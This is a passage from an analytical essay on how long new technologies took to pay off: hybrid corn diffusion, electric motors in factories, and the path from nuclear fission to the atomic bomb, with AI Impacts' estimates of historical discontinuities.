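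But learning from neighbours doesn't rule out a large role for profit. News of a large gain is more convincing than news of a small one, so hybrids could have spread by word of mouth everywhere and still have spread faster in Iowa. The evidence for profit comes from the differences between areas, which a theory based only on contact between neighbours would have to explain some other way.

### Ceilings that kept rising

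In 1960, Griliches expected the South to settle at roughly 70 to 80% hybrid seed, but Meyers and Rhode explain that by 1980 adoption had passed the ceilings estimated earlier and was approaching 100% almost everywhere. Dixon's *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980) re-estimated the speed of diffusion with more recent data and better statistical methods, and reassessed how far profitability explained the differences between states.

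Griliches, who replied to Dixon in the same year, had already written in 1960 that a ceiling was neither unique nor constant, and that better hybrids or better markets for corn would raise it. Hybrid seed also became relatively cheaper, falling from about 3.5 times the price of open-pollinated seed in the late 1930s to 1.8 times by the mid-1950s. His ceilings are therefore best read as the share of land on which hybrids were profitable at the time. They still fit an explanation based on profit, but they were poor forecasts of final adoption levels.

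The contrast in speed remains with the higher ceilings. If Alabama's true ceiling was close to 100%, the full change there required more adoption than Griliches thought and took even longer compared with the change in Iowa.

### Whether hybrids paid before 1936

Griliches assumed that hybrids were clearly better from the time they went on sale. Sutch denies this for the early 1930s. Hybrid seed cost $6 a bushel in Iowa during the Depression, and a bushel planted two acres, so the seed cost $3 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so Sutch calculates that a farmer needed more than nine extra bushels an acre to recover the price of the seed. In the Iowa tests before the drought of 1934, hybrids led by an average of about six bushels an acre on the participating farms, which were better run than most, equivalent to less than four on a typical farm.

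The result depends heavily on the price of corn and on what counts as the cost. A farmer who bought hybrid seed no longer needed the old kind, so the real cost was the difference in cost between the two. If the late-1930s price ratio also held earlier, that difference was about $2.14 an acre. The table shows how many extra bushels per acre a farmer would have needed to cover it at the 1931–32 corn price and at the late-1920s price of roughly 80 cents.

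| Cost of hybrid seed per acre | Corn at 32 cents | Corn at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (full price) | 9.4 bushels | 3.8 bushels |
| $2.14 (difference from old seed) | 6.7 bushels | 2.7 bushels |

At the bottom of the Depression, hybrids were unprofitable by either calculation. With corn at 80 cents, they would have been profitable on the better farms, and also on typical farms if only the difference in cost is counted. Sutch is right about the worst years, but his figures do not show that hybrids were unprofitable at higher corn prices.

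Wallace's company also gave selected farmers enough free seed for half their land, and in return took half of the extra crop. A farmer who accepted could gain from hybrids at little financial risk. The company usually chose one farmer on each lane, hoping the neighbours would notice.

Sutch credits much of the early adoption to promotion by the Department of Agriculture. Wallace ran the department from 1933 while keeping a financial interest in the seed company he had founded. He devoted its 1936 yearbook entirely to plant and animal breeding, and members of Congress distributed it widely to farmers. One headline in it promised yield advances of "up to 35 Percent" from hybrid corn. Wallace had a clear conflict of interest, but nobody has measured how many farmers the campaign persuaded. Its early effect can't have been large, since hybrids still covered only 6% of Iowa's corn land in 1935.

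The droughts of 1934 and 1936 are a stronger explanation for what followed. The president of one seed company said that in many parts of Iowa in 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn on the same farm. The next year, their share of corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Some of this rise would probably have happened anyway. Griliches's smooth curve for Iowa rises by about 17 points between 1936 and 1937, but he fitted it to figures that included the effect of the drought, so it cannot show what would have happened without one.

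Drought alone does not explain which states adopted hybrid corn first. Nebraska and Kansas lost nearly their whole crop in 1934 and 1936, yet Nebraska reached 10% hybrid corn only in 1939 and Kansas in about 1940. A drought in 1936 can also hardly explain why Georgia started in 1948. A drought could persuade farmers only where suitable hybrids were on sale and survived well enough for people to see the difference. Meyers and Rhode found that hybrids had such an advantage during drought in Iowa but not elsewhere.

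### Where the profit explanation holds

The best-supported part of Griliches's claim is that farmers switched faster in areas where hybrids offered a larger gain. It fits a large number of districts, and the main objections concern the shape of the curve, the final ceilings and the first few years in Iowa. South-western Nebraska is one exception. It was far from the best corn land, but its adoption curve had a slope of 0.90. Large farms may explain this, since corn acreage per farm rises towards the west.

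His measure of the gain was still crude. Meyers and Rhode recovered the yield figures that he had collected but used mostly in summary form. Hybrids outyielded open-pollinated corn by an average of 10.8 bushels an acre across all the fields in a district, but by only 6 bushels on farms that grew both. The two sets of figures cover different years and places, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that better farmers, or farmers with better land, switched first. If so, a simple comparison of yields overstates the gain from the seed itself.

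The claim about seed companies is plausible but less certain, because public breeders' decisions also determined when an area got its first good hybrids.

Profit explained year-to-year changes least well. In an appendix to his thesis, Griliches tried to predict the share of hybrid seed in eight Kansas districts between 1940 and 1954 from its profitability in the previous year or two. A simple time trend accounted for about 90% of the variation, and profitability added only 1 to 4 percentage points. He called the results "uniformly dismal". Yet by his estimate Kansas farmers were earning 300 to 1,000% on the extra cost of hybrid seed, so most of those who had not switched were passing up a large gain. He concluded that farmers' beliefs about profit had adjusted to the facts slowly and at a fairly steady rate. On this view, Iowa's 4.3 years and Alabama's 8.6 measure how long it took farmers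 to become convinced.

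## Electric motors in factories: decades between first use and higher productivity

American factories first used electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s. While an Iowa farmer could switch to hybrid corn by buying different seed the next spring, a factory owner who wanted electric motors already had a steam engine, a building designed around it and machines made to run from it, all of which could last for decades.

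### From the first motors to most of the power in factories

In 1821 Michael Faraday made a wire rotate around a magnet by passing a current through it. The motors built over the next few decades ran on batteries, which were far too expensive for a factory. The dynamo, which turns motion into electricity, provided cheaper current. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* lists a hand-driven generator in 1870, a motor powered by a generator in 1873 and a steam-driven generator in 1878. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, though Devine dates Thomas Edison's first sale of electric power to 1882.

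Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). That is the best date for the first demonstration, because this section is about when motors could do factory work. These early motors usually produced less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced larger ones, and by late 1886 about 250 of his motors, of up to 15 horsepower, were running in American cities.

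The table shows the share of power driving factory machines that came from electric motors, along with two productivity indexes by the economist John Kendrick (1879 = 100).

| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

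Electric motors took over half of factory power between 1899 and 1919 without any visible effect on productivity growth. Output per hour rose by 14% in the first of those decades and 12% in the second, slightly less than in the 1890s. Over the next ten years, it rose by 72%.

Motors also spread far more slowly than hybrid corn. Their share passed 10% in about 1903 and was still 86% in 1939, so if the ceiling was 100%, the 10–90 time was more than 35 years. As with corn, the national figure combines early and late adopters. Printers and publishers had over a quarter of the motor capacity in manufacturing in 1889, because they needed clean, steady power that was easy to control.

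### Gradual improvements and possible jumps

Electricity was cheap for small workshops almost from the start. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia that a common charge was $6 a month per horsepower, or less than 25 cents a day. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour and needed a man to look after it. Bell reckoned that the man's daily wage would buy five horsepower of electricity for a day. The largest steam engines burned as little as 1.5 pounds per horsepower per hour, so the owner of a big mill had much less to gain. Small users therefore benefited within a few years of the first demonstration, about three decades before the national productivity figures changed.

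Electricity then became cheaper as utilities built larger power stations and replaced steam engines with steam turbines. Alternating current, which is easier to send over long distances, let one station serve a wider area. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) dates a substantial fall in the real price of utility power to the years after 1914–17.

Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor, which Westinghouse began to sell in 1892, was lighter, simpler and cheaper than direct-current motors and gave off no sparks. But its speed was hard to change, while an ordinary direct-current motor's top speed was three or four times its lowest. This limitation mattered less after 1900, as manufacturers bought more machines that each did a single job.

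Sprague's motors are the most likely candidate for a performance jump, since the usual motor size rose from under one horsepower to as much as 15 within about two years. Converting this increase into years of progress would require a record of the most powerful motors of earlier years. Large steam engines already supplied 500 to 1,000 horsepower, so his motors did not raise the power available to a factory.

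Whether productivity jumped depends on how often it is measured. Output per hour grew by about 1.6% a year from 1879 to 1919. At that rate, the 72% rise of the next decade would have taken about 35 years instead of ten. Measured once a decade, productivity therefore jumped 25 years ahead of trend, which AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. Measured yearly, it grew by about 5% a year, which puts each new record only about two years ahead of the old trend, far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The 1920s are better described as a change in growth rate, like the one in American corn yields after 1936.

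### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. The whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were working. The shafting took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the entire factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short.

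The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts, an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

In group drive, each motor turns a short shaft that drives one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to use it on a large scale. By early 1892 it had 43 motors, each turning an average of about 120 feet of shafting. Group drive let a department stop its motor when it had no work, or run alone at night. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving reduced total costs by less than 1%. Group drive probably helped more by letting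 owners place related machines together in one workshop.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and move them later without stopping the others. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building, roofs could be lighter, and skylights became practical. David and Wright add that factories could spread out on a single storey, so materials moved through them faster and with fewer interruptions. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building.

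Engineers noticed these benefits early. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that using electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen motors and were willing to report their results, so it probably overstates the typical gain. Even if every factory had gained 30% during the 1920s, that would explain less than half of the rise in output per hour.

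Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine infers from engineers' debates, machine tool design and electricity supply that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still thought it was hard to say which system was better without knowing a plant's operating conditions.

The growth of unit drive also distorts the table above. A motor driving a group of machines needs only enough capacity for their average load plus a margin, because the machines rarely all reach their heaviest loads at once. A motor driving one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load. Individual motors therefore often had five to seven times as much total capacity as a single motor for the same group. Suppose half of a country's machines ran from shafts with 100 horsepower and the other half from individual motors with 500. Motors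 would have 83% of the horsepower but drive only half of the machines. This effect probably explains some of the increase from 53% to 78% in the 1920s, although steam-engine capacity also fell by 40%.

### Why owners kept their steam plants

Electricity can be the better technology for every new factory and still not be worth installing in old ones, because an owner cannot recover the money already spent on an existing plant. Suppose an old steam plant makes an article for $1.00 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric plant would make it for 85 cents, plus 25 cents to pay for the new building and machines, or $1.10 in all, so the owner should keep the old plant. Someone starting from nothing would pay the 25 cents either way, and would choose electricity at $1.10 over steam at $1.25.

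A long delay therefore does not show that factory owners were ignorant or slow to learn. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls building models in which adoption takes time even though every firm knows all the facts and maximises its profit. Griliches's Kansas corn growers, by contrast, had no old equipment to wear out and were slow to be convinced.

Unit drive also required several complementary investments:

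- **Machines.** Toolmakers had long built their machines to run from belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors.
- **Power supply.** In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on electricity that factories generated themselves. Ten years later, 57% of it ran on electricity from utilities, and a new factory no longer had to pay for its own power station.
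- **Skills.** The gains depended on a good layout, which many owners did not know how to design. From 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers, with free engineering help to install them.

Each of these made the others more useful. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes while few customers had electricity, and utilities could build large, cheap stations only if enough factories bought their power.

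### David's explanation of the 1920s

Economists in the late 1980s were puzzled that computers had raised measured productivity so little. David (1990) replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that the same thing had happened with electricity. In 1899, about two decades after the first practical light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, and their share took two more decades to pass half.

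David's main reason for the delay was that it did not pay to scrap steam and water plants that still worked. According to an interactive web summary of the article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he thought the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway. Elsewhere, owners added motors for group drive and often kept the old engines and belts, which left them with more capital for the same output and so lowered measured productivity. Architects and engineers also had to learn factory design one site at a time, and the firms that learned first could not stop others from copying them.

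David's figures concern total factor productivity, which is output compared with labour and capital together. Its annual growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in 1919–29 than in 1909–19. He found that the growth of electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of this acceleration, or 2.5 points.

The capital figures only partly fit his account. Output per unit of capital fell from 70 in 1899 to 49 in 1919, while owners were installing group drive. But it had already fallen from 100 to 70 over the previous twenty years, when factories had hardly any motors. Something else must have caused the earlier fall, and the same cause may have continued after 1899.

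### Later evidence and other causes

David and Wright checked whether the acceleration in productivity was widespread. Nearly every factory could use electricity, so it would be an unlikely cause if the acceleration had come from breakthroughs in only a few industries. They found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. This exception supports David's account, because he expected that industry to be among those that built modern factories early.

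They also found that output per unit of capital rose in all but two of seventeen industry groups during the 1920s, after falling in all of them in 1899–1909. It tended to rise more in industries that had electrified more. The war does not seem to explain the break, because trend growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year before it (1899–1914) to 5.1% after it (1919–29).

The link between motors and productivity is still only a correlation across industries. An industry with booming sales builds new factories with motors, but it can also gain from producing on a larger scale, whatever drives its machines. Comparing similar plants, or similar counties that got cheap power at different times, would be a stronger test. Histories of single firms mainly help show why owners changed over. The historian E. B. Kapstein concluded that the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut switched to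 unit drive chiefly because line shafts made it hard to expand.

Several other things changed at the same time. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought over a million people a year before 1914. Relative to general prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright give these labour market changes as much attention as electricity. Managers were also learning to coordinate production across whole companies. Henry Ford cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in five years, partly by buying mines and ships. The 2.5 points are therefore best read as a rough estimate of what accompanied electrification, including changes that motors did not cause.

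Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s, and less evenly across industries. This slowdown would be expected if part of the 1920s growth was a one-time gain from reorganising factories, though the collapse in investment could also explain it.

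Some of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time on training and reorganisation instead of making goods. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article, notes that an innovation may therefore seem to hurt productivity growth at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

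In a hypothetical factory, 100 workers make 100 articles a day. The owner puts ten of them to work on a new layout, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are producing something valuable that isn't counted as output. A year later, all 100 workers are making articles again, and they produce 120 a day. This is measured as a sudden gain in efficiency, but part of it is a return on the earlier work.

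If this happened on a large scale, American factories were improving faster before 1919 than the indexes show, and the acceleration in the 1920s was smaller. How much smaller is hard to say, because Kendrick's measure of capital includes buildings, machines and inventories but not the value of a better floor plan or a trained workforce. The J-curve also cannot explain the whole delay, because owners who only replaced the steam engine with a motor had not begun the reorganisation and so had made little of the investment that the statistics leave out.

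## Nuclear fission: from laboratory discovery to a bomb in under seven years

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki six years and eight months later, in August 1945. By comparison, factories used electric motors for about forty years before manufacturing productivity accelerated. The atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy for their weight as any earlier explosive. The first demonstration came either years before this performance jump or at the same moment, depending on which event one counts as the demonstration.

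### Why a chain reaction has a threshold

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. It can happen when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in most nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass turns into energy. The split also releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei.

Many of the neutrons released by fission never split another nucleus. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission therefore leads to an average of kⁿ fissions n generations later.

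| k | Average fissions in the 80th generation, from one at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.0006 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | about 2,050 |
| 2 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Every chain dies out below the threshold of k = 1, and growth just above it is slow. At k = 1.0006, the reaction takes 1,155 generations to double. Growth is even slower in a reactor because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after the fission, and the reaction cannot grow without them when k is so close to 1. The operators therefore have time to push in a control rod, which absorbs neutrons.

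When each fission causes well over one more on average (k well above 1), the chain reaction grows too fast for anyone to intervene. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, considered a sphere of pure uranium-235, the light isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. They estimated that each neutron would cause a new fission after 2.6 billionths of a second and that k would be about 2. At that rate, one fission leads to 2.4 × 10²⁴ in 81 generations, which take about a fifth of a millionth of a second. That many fissions would use up almost a kilogram of uranium and release as much energy as about 18,000 tons of TNT. Half of the energy comes in the last generation and 99.9% in the last ten, so the bomb must hold together until the end.

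Size matters because fissions produce neutrons throughout the material, while neutrons escape only through the surface. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1, and it varies with the material's shape, purity and density. Frisch and Peierls calculated the critical radius as 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus. They put that distance at 2.6 centimetres, which gave a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of 600 grams. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls this estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound.

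In natural uranium, the heavier isotope, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons for a solid block of any size to sustain a chain reaction. Spreading the uranium through a moderator such as graphite can solve this problem, because the moderator slows the neutrons and makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. The first reactors worked this way, but the method is too slow for a powerful bomb. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit another nucleus. In about the same time, the heat would burst the container and end the reaction, with an explosion no greater than one from ordinary high explosives. A powerful bomb needed fast neutrons, and therefore nearly pure uranium-235 or another material that splits as easily.

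### From barium to a working pile

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it. They thought they had made elements heavier than uranium, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for that work in 1938. In December of that year, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is a little over half as heavy as uranium, so it could hardly have formed unless the uranium nucleus had broken apart. Early in 1939, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result as fission and calculated the energy it releases.

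Other physicists took up the discovery at once. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts that four American laboratories confirmed fission before the end of a conference where physicists were discussing the news. By April 1939, two teams at Columbia University had published evidence that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits, so a chain reaction might be possible.

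The idea of a practical bomb took longer. Earlier discussions had mostly concerned natural uranium, in which an explosion seemed either impossible or achievable only with enormous quantities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Rudolf Peierls published a theory of critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but put no numbers into his formulas, because physicists knew the required values only roughly. Around February 1940 Frisch, by then his colleague in Britain, asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

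Frisch and Peierls estimated that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They proposed making the bomb in two parts, each too small to explode, with a mechanism to bring them together quickly. They thought separating enough uranium-235 would take several months at best, but it took the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, until 1945. They had warned that the work would be harder if the critical mass was larger than they estimated, and it was much larger.

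Fermi, now in the United States, worked on a chain reaction in natural uranium. His team needed to know how close each arrangement of uranium and graphite came to the threshold, and they could measure this without crossing it. If k is below 1, a fission started by a neutron from outside sets off a chain that ends after an average total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

fissions. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The count therefore climbs steeply as a pile approaches the critical size, which shows how much more material it needs. The physicists built thirty piles below that size before the final one. Days before it was complete, Fermi could predict almost to the brick when it would become self-sustaining.

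The final pile, Chicago Pile-1, stood in a squash court under the University of Chicago's sports stadium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* lists more than six tons of uranium metal, 34 tons of uranium oxide and almost 400 tons of graphite. On 2 December 1942, George Weil pulled out the last control rod step by step. After each early step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as the formula predicts for a k below 1. In mid-afternoon he pulled the rod out another foot, and the count kept rising.

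The pile reached a k of 1.0006 and a power of about half a watt. It had no cooling system or radiation shield. According to the Department of Energy's accounts, it ran for 28 minutes, while Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that it was critical for four and a half minutes.

### What the plants did between 1942 and 1945

The pile demonstrated a chain reaction but produced almost no material for a bomb. It mattered militarily as a step towards plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium after two radioactive decays, and plutonium splits about as readily as uranium-235. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element. The two isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them requires a process that exploits their small difference in weight.

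The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb explains most of the delay. In May 1941, physicists at Berkeley had made 28 millionths of a gram. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.2 kilograms, roughly 220 million times as much. If a reactor makes about one plutonium atom for each fission, Fermi's pile would have needed some 30 million years to make enough for that bomb at the half watt it produced on its first day. Even at 200 watts, which the Nuclear Museum gives as its eventual maximum, it would have needed about 80,000 years. Making that much plutonium in a month takes around 200 megawatts, about 400 million times the pile's first-day power. A reactor that powerful also needs cooling, shielding and a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

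The uranium route also had a problem of scale, because each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed into about 140 kilograms of natural uranium. Frisch and Peierls proposed to separate it in long vertical tubes with one hot and one cold surface, because the lighter isotope gathers slightly near the hot one. They estimated that producing 100 grams a day would take about 100,000 tubes. The Manhattan Project built its main separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it used several methods, including an electromagnetic one developed by Ernest Lawrence.

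These plants took most of the project's time and money. According to figures cited in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, about 90% of the cost went on building factories and producing the bomb material. The plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost $350 million of a total of about $2 billion.

The government paid for later steps before earlier ones had succeeded. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, authorised the design and construction of Hanford on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's pile worked. The Army had already acquired land at Oak Ridge. A larger reactor started there in 1943, and a small test reactor started at Hanford in March 1944. The Nuclear Museum describes the Oak Ridge reactor and Hanford's first production reactor as modelled on Fermi's pile.

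Motors had required complementary investments too, but toolmakers, power companies and factory owners each had to wait for the others. For the bomb, a single wartime customer paid for everything at once, including two rival methods of making the fissile material. The project's managers also had a fairly good idea of how long the work would take. Arthur Compton, who took charge of the plutonium research in December 1941, proposed to achieve a chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. The chain reaction came a month early and the bomb about six months late.

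Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. In the plutonium bomb, ordinary explosives squeezed a ball of plutonium until it passed the threshold. Compression works because neutrons in denser material travel a shorter distance before they hit a nucleus. At twice the density, the critical radius halves and the critical mass falls to a quarter. The project tested this design in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, under the code name Trinity. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

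### Three candidates for the first demonstration

The table gives the time from each candidate to the performance jump and to the first military use. It dates the jump to Trinity because that was the first nuclear explosion.

| First demonstration | Lag to the performance jump | Lag to first military use |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6 years 7 months | 6 years 8 months |
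| Chicago Pile-1, December 1942 | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Trinity, July 1945 | none | less than a month |

The three events nearly coincide only if Trinity is the starting point. Korzekwa also starts from Trinity when he describes the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to his rule that first versions are of little practical use. If the starting point is the pile, nuclear technology followed his rule closely, since the pile's half a watt could barely have lit a small bulb.

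The discovery of fission is the weakest candidate for the first demonstration, because Hahn and Strassmann were trying to identify the products of an experiment, not to make a device or method work. If producing fission unintentionally were enough, the first demonstration would date to 1934.

Whether the pile or Trinity counts as the first demonstration depends on which technology is being dated. The pile was the first reactor, and it worked as intended. But it was not a weak early version of the bomb in the way that Shull's expensive crosses of 1908 were an early version of hybrid corn. It relied on slow neutrons, which could not have driven a powerful explosion however much its builders improved it, so the bomb's first demonstration was Trinity. The lag was zero for the uranium design, because its first explosion was at Hiroshima.

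The lag is short on this definition because the difficult work came before the demonstration, not because the bomb was quick or easy to develop. Unlike factory owners, who could start with one small motor, the bomb's makers had to collect a critical mass before they could explode anything, and by then they had built the plants that would supply further bombs.

Secrecy also made the bomb seem far more sudden to the public than to the scientists who had watched k approach 1. The scientists at the pile were so confident of success that Eugene Wigner had bought the wine for the celebration a year in advance. Laura Fermi gave a party for her husband's colleagues the week the pile first worked, but she could not find out why they kept congratulating him until she read an official report after Japan's defeat.

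### Seven thousand years of progress

The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. The Nagasaki bomb, called Fat Man, had the explosive energy of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT and weighed 4.67 tonnes:

21,000 / 4.67 ≈ 4,500

Gunpowder has a factor of about 0.55. The highest factor that AI Impacts found before the atomic bomb was about 1.8, for hexanitrobenzene. Grace, using rounded figures, says chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years.

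The increase from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or roughly one every 500 years. The increase from 2 to 4,500 was a factor of 2,250, or about 11.1 doublings, which would have taken around 5,600 years at the old rate.

AI Impacts also assumed exponential growth and arrived at about 7,000 years. Most of the difference comes from rounding. If gunpowder starts at 0.55 in the year 800 and hexanitrobenzene reaches 1.8 in 1942, the factor doubles only about every 670 years, and the jump comes to about 7,500 years. A slight change in the end points thus moves the result by almost two thousand years. With linear growth of 0.0015 a year, the gain would have taken about three million years. AI Impacts reports only that a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

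All of these answers are far above the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity, and Grace counts the bomb among only ten events that were both large and robust. But the exact number of years means little, because chemical bonds cannot store enough energy for chemists to have followed the old trend for another 7,000 years. Octanitrocubane, a much later explosive, has a factor of only about 2.4.

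The comparison is also uneven, as AI Impacts points out, because it counts the whole weight of the atomic bomb but only the explosive filling of the others. The largest British conventional bomb of the war, the Grand Slam, weighed 9.9 tonnes and released as much energy as 6.5 tonnes of TNT, a factor of 0.66. Fat Man was about 6,800 times as effective as the complete Grand Slam, and 2,500 times as effective as hexanitrobenzene alone. Counting only Fat Man's 6.2 kilograms of plutonium would raise its factor to 3.4 million, but the plutonium could not have exploded without the heavy assembly around it.

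The jump shrinks or disappears on other metrics, such as the size of a single man-made explosion or the cost per ton of explosive power. In 1917 a munitions ship blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Canada, with the energy of about 2,900 tonnes of TNT, and Fat Man's explosion was only about seven times larger. AI Impacts doubts that the first atomic bombs were any improvement in cost per ton.

### The energy gap and the chain reaction

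AI Impacts attributes the jump to the huge gap between the energies of chemical and nuclear reactions, rather than to the sharp threshold of a chain reaction. A molecule of TNT weighs almost as much as an atom of uranium-235, but it releases about 10 electron volts when it explodes, while the uranium atom releases about 200 million when it splits. Weight for weight, complete fission therefore releases about 20 million times as much energy as TNT. Fat Man released only 4,500 times as much, because most of its weight was not plutonium and only about one kilogram of the plutonium split.

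On this view, any other way of releasing nuclear energy in a weapon would also have produced a jump. A chain reaction that released only chemical amounts of energy would still have had a threshold, but it would not have made a very powerful weapon. AI Impacts expects something similar with fuel. If people one day store energy in nuclear form, the amount stored per kilogram may rise just as suddenly, though perhaps not the amount per dollar.

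The formula that Frisch and Peierls gave for the energy of a bomb supports this view. With M for the mass of uranium, r for its radius, r₀ for the critical radius and τ for the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), it reads:

E = 0.2 M (r² / τ²) (√(r / r₀) − 1)

In Frisch and Peierls's formula, the energy released is zero at the critical radius and grows smoothly above it, so passing the threshold does not by itself cause a large explosion. Frisch and Peierls expected a 5-kilogram bomb to equal several thousand tons of dynamite and a 1-kilogram bomb to be about 500 times weaker, or roughly ten tons. Their estimates of the mass needed were too low, but the pattern does not depend on them. A ten-ton explosion from a device as heavy as Fat Man would have had a relative effectiveness of about 2, the same as a good chemical explosive. In principle, a series of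 increasingly powerful atomic bombs could have covered the range between 2 and Fat Man's 4,500.

Nobody had a reason to build that series. Even the weakest bomb needs a critical mass, and producing the material for one was the expensive part. Once the project had the material, a design that used it well was worth far more than one that barely exploded. The need for a critical mass therefore helps explain why no weak atomic bombs came first, but not how powerful the bomb could be. It also kept nuclear energy out of the record of explosives until 1945. Physicists had known since the early twentieth century that radioactive atoms release a great deal of energy, but they had no way to make many atoms release it at once.

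Grace lists two more factors that may have contributed to the jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. And by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, so there was no earlier period of small, gradually improving efforts. Both factors explain the bomb's timing better than its power. A smaller budget or an earlier discovery could have moved the first test by years, but splitting a uranium nucleus would still have released 20 million times as much energy as a molecule of TNT.

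## What the first atomic bombs and reactors were worth

Whether the atomic bomb's military value arrived with its jump in explosive power depends on what counts as value. The bomb might have been a cheaper explosive, a better way to destroy a city, the reason Japan gave up, or the start of an arsenal that generals could plan with, and each of these has a different date. The value seems to have come with the jump because the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later.

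### The price of explosive power

AI Impacts compared the cost of explosives per unit of energy released. The table gives its estimates in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent.

| Explosive | Year given | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs, cost of making one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
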